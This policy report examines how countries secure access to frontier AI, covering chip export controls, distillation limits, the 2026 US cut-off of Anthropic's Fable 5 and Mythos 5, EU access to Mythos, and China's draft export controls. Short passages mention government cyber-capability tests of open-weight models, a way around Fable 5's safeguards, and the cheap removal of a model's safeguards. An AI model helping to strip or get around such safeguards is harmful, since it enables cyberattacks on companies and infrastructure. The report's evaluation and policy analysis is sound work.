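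Korea's financial regulator now wants to ease its "network separation" rules, which limit banks' use of outside AI and security services. The regulator's chairman told parliament that banks have no choice but to use AI to defend themselves against AI. Better basic security would also help. Park reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

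### How capable the downloadable models are

The danger from open weights depends on what the model can do. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Their results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

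One test measured how far models could get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven.

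The simulated network had no active defenders, and the evaluators gave the model initial access, so a real company would be harder to attack. But the comparison with American models may make Kimi K3 look less useful to a criminal than it is. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer of those models would get refusals, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights.

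*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises an AISI analysis which found that open-weight models narrowed the gap with closed ones on cyber tasks during 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that removing such a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. A country that hoped to keep this capability from attackers therefore had about five months to prepare its defences, regardless of what it allowed on its own market.

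### Foreign competitors that use the model

A ban can also put A's companies at a disadvantage. If a model makes software, translation or customer support cheaper to produce, companies in other countries can use it to undercut A's companies, both in A and abroad. A could forbid imports made with the banned model, but it could rarely tell whether the model had been used to write a foreign program. Hairdressers and builders face much less of this competition, because their customers cannot easily buy from abroad.

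The size of the disadvantage depends on the best model that A still permits. Suppose a translation job costs €100 without AI, €90 with the banned model and €92 with a permitted one. A's translators then have a cost disadvantage of €2. If A banned every foreign model and had no good one of its own, the disadvantage would be €10.

Chinese industry experts made a similar argument when the House committees began asking DoorDash about its models. They warned in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the committees' chairmen partly agree, since they found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The number of sales a company would lose by switching is unknown,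 and for a company like Airbnb, support software is probably a small part of its total costs.

### What a ban can still achieve

Many governments that restricted DeepSeek wanted to protect data, and a ban can still do that while the weights remain available. Blocking the chatbot at work keeps civil servants from pasting confidential files into it. Companies that run the weights on their own servers also avoid sending their data to the developer. The House committees accept that hosting Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

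A ban can also reduce everyday use. Most people use whatever is in the app store or on their work computer, and running a large model at home takes skill and expensive hardware. The effect is weaker if other companies host the same weights under their own brand, which is legal in most countries. Companies that obey a ban also reduce their legal risk, such as claims that they unlawfully sent customers' personal data abroad.

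Keeping data at home does not address every concern. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss, and this behaviour would come with the weights. The Czech exception leaves this risk in place, while the American order addresses it but requires tracing every product built on DeepSeek.

The case for acting early is strongest where the aim is to avoid dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and switching gets harder as a company builds more products on a model. A government that intends to keep foreign models out of its power grid would do better to act before grid operators install them. It should also consider which models the operators would use instead, since a foreign supplier can cut off a hosted service but not downloaded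 weights.

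## Controls on chips and other inputs

When country A bans a model made by a firm in country B, the firm keeps the chips it will use to train its next model. A control on inputs can deprive the firm of chips like these, but only if the state imposing it controls something the firm cannot get elsewhere.

The United States has used such controls against China since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American leaders, and people disagree about whether this means the controls have failed.

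### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. American and Japanese companies make most of the equipment that factories need to deposit, etch and inspect each layer.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and others design AI chips using mainly American software and outsource the manufacturing. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that nearly all the major AI chips now depend on one family of production processes at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It cites estimates that AI chips use about 60% of those processes' capacity in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot expand quickly, however much customers offer to pay, because cleanrooms take years to build.

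An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The wider memory industry had more than 20 major suppliers in the mid-1990s and now has three or four.

The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. The host country can stop a data centre by withholding building permits or electricity, but the developer may find space in another country.

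| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
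| Data centres and rented computing power | Cloud companies in many countries | Host country, United States |

### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

The United States can block steps that happen abroad because of its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law covers a product made in another country if two conditions hold:

1. The manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology.
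2. The product is going to a destination, company or use that the rule lists.

The manufacturer then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, even if no American company takes part in the sale. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, with American design software, for a customer in China. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because every leading factory uses American tools.

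A company that breaks the rule risks a large fine. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. In serious cases, the American government can also forbid American companies to supply the offender. This would be worse than a fine for TSMC, which could not run its factories for long without American spare parts, software and engineers.

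A state with only a large market cannot make a comparable threat. Suppose A passed a law requiring TSMC to get A's permission before making chips for the firm in B. If TSMC refused to comply, A could fine its local subsidiary or ban its chips. But TSMC sells mainly to chip designers in other countries, so A could seriously harm it only by keeping out the phones, cars and computers that contain its chips. A's consumers would suffer first, and TSMC could sell the freed capacity to other customers.

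Other countries can write similar rules if they control a scarce input. In October 2025, China announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese export licence. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce with Washington. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). That share, much more than the size of its consumer market, allowed China to make the threat.

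### ASML as European leverage

Nobody can build a factory for the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, which seems to put the EU in a similar position, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them. EU law provides a common framework for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, and national authorities, not the European Commission, issue the licences. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older types of machine.

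The EU could act jointly under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which also allows export restrictions. A qualified majority of member states would first have to agree that another country was coercing the EU. The Dutch would bear much of the cost, although other member states would largely make the decision.

The United States also has leverage over ASML, because the company builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the Netherlands withheld machines to put pressure on the United States, Washington could stop exports of the light sources, and ASML would soon be unable to finish new machines. The two governments have so far preferred to coordinate. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own.

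An embargo on the United States alone would do little to slow American AI. It would affect Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona, but most chips for American developers come from Taiwan. To reach those developers, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea, which are not parties to the dispute. European companies would also suffer, because they buy the same chips and rent computing power from data centres that use them.

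The effect would also be slow. Factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, and the lack of new ones would limit them only when they tried to expand. ASML could disrupt production sooner by refusing to service installed machines, but this would reduce the supply of chips for phones and cars as well as for AI. ASML, which had sales of €28.3 billion in 2024, would lose its largest customers, and they would have a strong incentive to fund a competitor.

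A smaller dispute in the autumn of 2025 gives an idea of the risk. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers warned of production stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, so a dispute over EUV machines could do far more damage.

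In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht lists export controls on ASML's machines as one way states that have missed out on AI might try to slow it. He calls this a "desperation move" that may well go against Dutch and European economic interests. That seems right about an actual embargo, but the possibility of one is worth more as a deterrent, because an American government considering cutting Europe off from AI would have to take even an unlikely response into account. The deterrent would still depend on the Dutch being willing to risk their most valuable company, and the Nexperia case makes their willingness doubtful.

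### Huawei without American customers and without chips

Huawei faced both market-access limits and input controls, at different times. After the congressional warning of 2012, the large American carriers avoided its network equipment, though some small rural ones continued to buy it. Huawei's revenue still nearly quadrupled, from 220 billion yuan in 2012 to 859 billion in 2019, because it sold phones and networks almost everywhere else.

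In May 2019 the United States began requiring licences for American companies that supplied Huawei. Then, in 2020, it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. TSMC, which had made Huawei's best phone chips, stopped deliveries in September of that year. Huawei's annual reports give the following figures:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|
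| 2019 | 859 | +19% |
| 2020 | 891 | +4% |
| 2021 | 637 | −29% |
| 2022 | 642 | +1% |
| 2023 | 704 | +10% |
| 2024 | 862 | +22% |

Part of the fall in 2021 came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Reuters reported at the time that Honor had brought in about 90 billion yuan in 2019. If it contributed the same amount in 2020, the rest of Huawei shrank by about 21% in 2021, compared with 29% for the company as a whole. Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get the parts for its phones, so one could also count the whole fall as an effect of the controls.

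Huawei's revenue breakdown also suggests that chips were the main cause. Revenue from consumer products, mostly phones, fell by half, while sales to telecom carriers fell by 7% and sales to other businesses rose slightly. New phones need the most advanced chips, whereas network equipment can often use older ones. But Huawei's phones had also lost Google's apps in 2019, which hurt sales outside China.

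The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two tools. Huawei had never earned much in the United States, so being shut out of that market mainly limited its future growth, but the chip rules affected its phones in every country. Losing the European market, where it had many customers, would have hurt Huawei more than losing the American one did.

Huawei's research budget matters more for AI than its sales do. It spent about 142 billion yuan on research and development in 2020 and slightly more in 2021, despite the collapse in revenue. This corresponds to an e of about zero in the earlier formula for the delay from a lost market. Huawei had large reserves and no outside shareholders to satisfy, so an AI developer with heavy debts might not sustain its research spending in the same way.

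However, even a full research budget did not make up for Huawei's loss of access to TSMC's factories. Huawei's best phone chip in 2020 was made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process. When Huawei returned with a new high-end chip in August 2023, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it with a 7-nanometre process, a generation older.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

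Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A normal cluster for frontier work has about 100,000 chips, so the permitted amount is far too small for training a frontier model.

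The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers, it needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of those older arrangements are contestable, so parts of the rule may be challenged in court.

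Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exemption for buyers whose headquarters are in the United States. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their own exports to the United States. Washington is therefore using access to its market to support an input control. This could work on a country like Malaysia, which cannot easily replace American buyers.

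The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed and fall another six months behind the frontier every year. Its best model trailed by about three months in early December 2026, so after a year without overseas chips it would trail by about nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also expects Chinese models to fall behind by up to nine months. By comparison, the earlier estimate for a developer that lost a fifth of its revenue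 was a single delay of three weeks to four months.

Moonshot's expectation may not come true, since it is a forecast by unnamed people about a complete loss of access. The American government can grant licences, and Moonshot may find Chinese chips that do part of the work. A developer that releases models less often may also improve them more with each release. But Moonshot knows its computing needs better than outsiders do, and a company that depends on customers and investors has little reason to spread bad news about its next model.

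The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to take over the chips that Chinese companies give up. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, which may be a first sign of this shift. So the rule probably slows Chinese developers and makes computing power slightly cheaper for their American competitors, but it doesn't slow frontier AI development.

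### Limits on distillation

The answers an AI model gives are also an input, because rivals can train their own models on them. The model's developer can restrict this input by limiting who uses its service and how. It can refuse customers from certain countries, forbid training on the answers, and suspend accounts that seem to be collecting them in bulk. It can also hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful to anyone who wants to copy the model's abilities.

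OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened such safeguards, which appears to have delayed at least one Chinese model. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the Business Times' sources said the safeguards were part of the reason it had not appeared. The same person thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

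The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes the chip rule and the safeguards as simultaneous pressures on Chinese developers, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to any future delay. The two also interact, because a developer that cannot copy a stronger model needs to run more experiments of its own, which require chips.

Restricting distillation can have only a limited effect, because a follower can still learn from the best open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor how anyone uses them. A follower may also respond by making its models more efficient. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as the delayed model, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also makes it harder for ordinary customers to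 check how the model reached its answer.

Country A cannot use this control because it has no frontier model whose answers it could withhold. Its regulator could only ask the firm in B to protect its models better, which the firm already has commercial reasons to do.

### The gap after four years of controls

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how Chinese developers are doing under the controls. Raschka gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, counted from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

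Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculates a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability. The gap is therefore between three and seven months, depending on what is tested. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

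The lag has shrunk since early 2025 by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out that January, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Barczentewicz argues that the gap between the best closed models and all others widened over the year to May 2026. Both findings may be correct, because he relies on an analysis of what customers gain from the models and pay for them, and a small lead on a test can be worth a lot to a company that needs the best model.

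Restrictions on chips cannot explain the whole lag. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released, although Amazon faces no restrictions on the chips it can buy. Companies decide how much to invest in the models they publish, and most American developers keep their strongest models closed.

### Leaks and substitutes

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the narrowing gap as proof that the controls do not work. They argue that three years of increasingly strict rules failed to secure a lasting American lead and pushed China to build a cheaper and more independent AI industry. They think the United States should keep its models open to the world and regulate AI at home.

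The controls have leaked. Barczentewicz refers to reports that restricted chips reached China through other countries. Quartz (2026) describes uncertainty over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had obtained advanced chips without the necessary licences. BIS (2026) stated in guidance of 31 May that sales to these subsidiaries required a licence, and a spokesperson said the requirement had existed since 2023. If many sellers overlooked the requirement during those three years, it restricted little.

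However, leaks in the controls also weaken the inference from the narrow gap. Until November 2026 Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad, and they could copy American models more easily than they can now. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. Chinese developers' success shows that they can do well under incomplete controls, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would do under complete ones.

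Chinese developers treat chips as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot expects to need twice as long for a new model without such chips, which is evidence that chips matter more than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest.

The argument about substitution is stronger. According to Barczentewicz, China's own production has accelerated, including SMIC's manufacturing, Huawei's Ascend AI chips and CXMT's memory. He concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI without stopping it, and have sped up the search for domestic alternatives. China had begun subsidising its chip industry years before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no other suppliers, which subsidies could not do.

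The Chinese government seems to value Chinese AI developers as customers for domestic chipmakers. In January 2026 the United States eased its export policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now consider license applications case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that, to direct demand to domestic manufacturers, Beijing then discouraged its developers from buying the H200, although it is better than the Chinese chips available to them.

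Some take China's decision to replace American chips with its own as a sign that it is not pursuing the most capable AI above all else. The switch slows Chinese AI for now, because developers have to use weaker chips while the domestic industry catches up. It also limits what Washington can achieve by relaxing the controls, since China may not return to American suppliers after deciding to become independent.

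Some inputs take longer to replace than others. A developer can replace a cloud provider within months if another has spare chips. Huawei needed three years to get a high-end phone chip from a Chinese factory, and no company outside the Netherlands sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A control on lithography therefore remains effective for longer than one on rented computing power, but it takes longer to have an effect because the target can keep using the machines it already has.

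All this evidence comes from controls on developers that were behind. Nobody has restricted the inputs of the leading American developers, and the United States, which could do it most easily, has shown no wish to. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could reduce the supply of new chips if they acted together, but all four depend on the United States for their security.

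## Who decides which foreigners get access

Country A can forbid the firm in B to sell a model, but it cannot compel a sale. A's hospitals can get the newest model only if the firm offers it to them and B's government allows it. For most countries, only the firm's decision mattered in practice until June 2026, when the United States barred all foreigners from two models that Anthropic had already released.

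Refusals by developers and refusals by governments need different remedies. A developer that refuses for commercial reasons may agree to a higher price, and one that worries about misuse may agree if the customer improves its security. A government that refuses on national security grounds is unlikely to be swayed by either, and the developer cannot overrule it.

### Refusal by the developer

Developers decide in their terms of service which countries and companies they serve. OpenAI and Anthropic use these terms to refuse customers in China. They could also refuse customers in any other country, and no general rule of international law would require them to give a reason.

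Some developers run trusted-access programmes, which restrict models with dangerous abilities to organisations that the developer or a government has approved. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from a thief, so the developer checks the customer as well as the request.

Anthropic uses both open sale and trusted access for what is essentially one model. It offered Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to approved partners. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep users away from its hacking abilities (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

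A hospital or power company in A can apply to a trusted-access programme, but it has no right to a place. GovAI found that delays in Europe had stopped by early 2026, but it covered only publicly released models. As the strongest models move into trusted-access programmes, a country can get every public product on time and still lack the model its defenders most want.

Governments also influence who gets a place. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other big developers now let the US government approve or reject customers for their strongest models. A rejected applicant may not know whether the company or the government turned it down.

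### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers would give the authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release, according to CEPA. Ten days after the signing, the government used compulsion against one developer.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

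Anthropic replied publicly that the method was narrow and unlocked the hacking abilities in only one instance. It also believed the same method worked on other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially stop all developers from releasing new frontier models.

The department used an "is informed" letter, by which it tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. The letters are private and often precede a public rule. They are quick because the department does not have to publish a draft and wait for comments. But nobody had used one to cut off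 every foreigner from a product that had needed no licence before.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

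The second ground fits the concern about hacking but not the breadth of the order. The risk that Russian intelligence might obtain a model is a reason to refuse a customer in Moscow, and perhaps one in a country with lax controls, but it is a weak reason to refuse an ordinary customer in Toronto.

American law has long treated some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a German engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Germany, which lawyers call a deemed export. The department applied this idea to AI models and required a licence for foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

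This required two new legal steps. The department had to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules covered weights or source code. It also had to treat a request sent over the internet as a release of that technology, although the customer receives only an answer and the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

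An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. That claim looks strong on remote access, but the government withdrew the order before the case resolved much, so the department could try its argument again.

Anthropic could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign. An online service normally knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. A filter based on location would have misclassified both a French student in Boston and an American in Paris. The company disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, and left its weaker models running. Customers using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to the models' supplier.

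On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were.

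The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Users abroad, who had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, could use it again the next day, with tighter safeguards.

Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so it did not return to general foreign use. In July, The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* still described it as limited to a handful of trusted American organisations and vetted partners. For a bank in A, the end of the government's ban therefore made no immediate difference to Mythos access, because the developer's own restriction remained.

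The order also affected development, and a foreign market rule could hardly do so as directly. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the company's best model without a licence, even in the United States. Kahn cites the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who suspected that some people worried about AI risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. Two weeks cannot have slowed it much, but a lasting ban would deprive an American laboratory of help from many of its researchers, and only the American government could impose one.

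### Europe's wait for Mythos

European politicians reacted mainly to the speed of the cut-off. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, called for Europe to reserve its market largely for European technology and to build its own frontier AI. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

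At the G7 summit in France, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to frontier models. CEPA points out that allies would have to compete for a place on a list that Washington could change at will.

The EU was already trying to get Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model. The negotiations took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they must have begun around April. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months before ENISA received it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners.

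If these dates are right, Anthropic made its promise within days of the American order. The order can explain the wait until the end of June, but another ten weeks passed after the order ended. Nobody has published the reasons. Anthropic may have wanted security guarantees, or ENISA may have needed time to prepare. Officials in Washington may also have had a say.

ENISA's access was also already out of date when it began testing, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, still sees an advantage in ENISA's access, because European officials could now examine the model themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's account. OpenAI had given the agency its latest models earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).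 Both companies operate under the same American government and the same AI Act, so the EU's access depended on the company as well as on the law.

The AI Act did little to help. The Commission's powers to inspect models began only on 2 August, after most of the wait had passed, and they cover only models on the EU market. If Anthropic had approved no European customers for Mythos 5, it could argue that the model was not on that market. The Commission's strongest sanction, removing a model from the market, would then have no effect because Anthropic would already be withholding it.

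Even a successful demand would have given the Commission only the right to test Mythos. Officials could have checked whether Anthropic had assessed the risks properly, but they could not have given the model to a Greek hospital or a Dutch port to look for flaws in its computers, which is what a country's defenders need it for. The Act also gives the Commission no power over the Commerce Department.

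Competition law comes closer to compelling supply. The EU can, in exceptional cases, order a dominant company to deal with others, and in 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. But the product generally has to be indispensable, which would be hard to show for any one AI model because several developers offer models within months of each other. A company can also defend a refusal that has an objective reason, and an American export ban would be a strong one.

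### China's draft controls of October 2026

A country that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones, but the Chinese government has begun to claim a similar power over who can access them. In June 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the talks covered closed, open and unreleased models. An expert panel had proposed in May that developers should not publish the most sensitive models, or should offer them only within China.

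The draft of 16 October is milder on that point. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited exports and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited group includes the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and AI agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure.

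The restrictions for ordinary commercial models matter more to foreign buyers. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft also sets thresholds for agents, such as the ability to coordinate 60 at once or use 200 outside tools. Some designs for AI chips and memory would also need licences.

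Two exemptions limit the effect of the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not cover access through websites, apps, programming interfaces or online software subscriptions. They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The controls would mostly apply to the sale or licensing of the technology itself, changes in who controls a company, and the installation of unpublished models on servers abroad.

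Under these rules, the restrictions would cover ERNIE 5.0 but not the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. All three models have more than two trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and would meet the condition on ranking instead, but it would also be exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights.

A foreign company could therefore keep using ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, but it would need Chinese approval to run the model in its own data centre. The American order, by contrast, stopped people from using a model online. The Chinese exemption still leaves foreign users exposed to sudden cut-offs, because Beijing or the developer could end an online service overnight but could not easily take back an installed copy.

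The exemption for open releases may also be narrower than it appears. It covers technology that is already public, but the ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology. This suggests that a developer might need a licence before publishing the weights of a new model above the thresholds. If so, Beijing could block the next Kimi model's release abroad without restricting the one that people have already downloaded. Whether it can depends on the wording of the final rules. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

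### Remedies and the cut-offs they cover

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states combine several protections, since none covers everything: guarantees of access, the ability to run models at home, open weights, regional pooling, skilled people and better basic security. Others would add chip-industry assets or a jointly built frontier model. The table shows how far each main protection helps against three events.

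| Remedy | Developer refuses or withdraws | Home government forbids supply | Newer models stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | Partly | No | Only if the contract includes them |
| Agreement with the government | No | Partly | Only if the developer offers them |
| Licensed closed model on domestic hardware | Partly | Partly | No |
| Stored open weights on domestic hardware | Yes, for the stored model | Yes, for the stored model | No |
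| Joint procurement | Partly | Little | Partly |
| Chip-industry assets | Little | Partly | Partly |
| Jointly built frontier model | Yes | Yes, while chips remain available | Yes, if it keeps pace |

**Guarantees.** A contract can oblige a developer to give notice before it withdraws a model and to keep the old version running while customers switch. This protects A's hospitals if the firm changes its products or prices. It does not help when B's government forbids supply, because the firm has to obey its own country's law and contracts usually excuse it for doing so. Most customers had no contractual remedy in June, and a better contract might have got them a refund but would not have kept the model available.

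An agreement between governments deals with the other half of the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies if a government breaks its word. One model is the Pentagon's security-of-supply arrangements with many allies. Each side promises to help the other get priority deliveries, although the arrangements are not legally binding.

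A binding treaty would probably still contain a national security exception, as trade agreements normally do, and the June order rested on national security. The treaty could still be useful if it forced officials to consult allies first. The Commerce Department seems to have overlooked the effect on allies on 12 June, and a week's notice might have produced the narrower exemptions of 26 June without the worldwide shutdown. The treaty would not bind the developer, which could still limit its model to a few approved customers.

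Satellite navigation shows that allies may put little trust in such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even less credible, because private companies with their own obligations control the models.

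Guarantees can also come with restrictions. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a vast American-backed data centre campus, and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A country that makes the same bargain has a better claim to American models but loses some freedom to fall back on Chinese ones.

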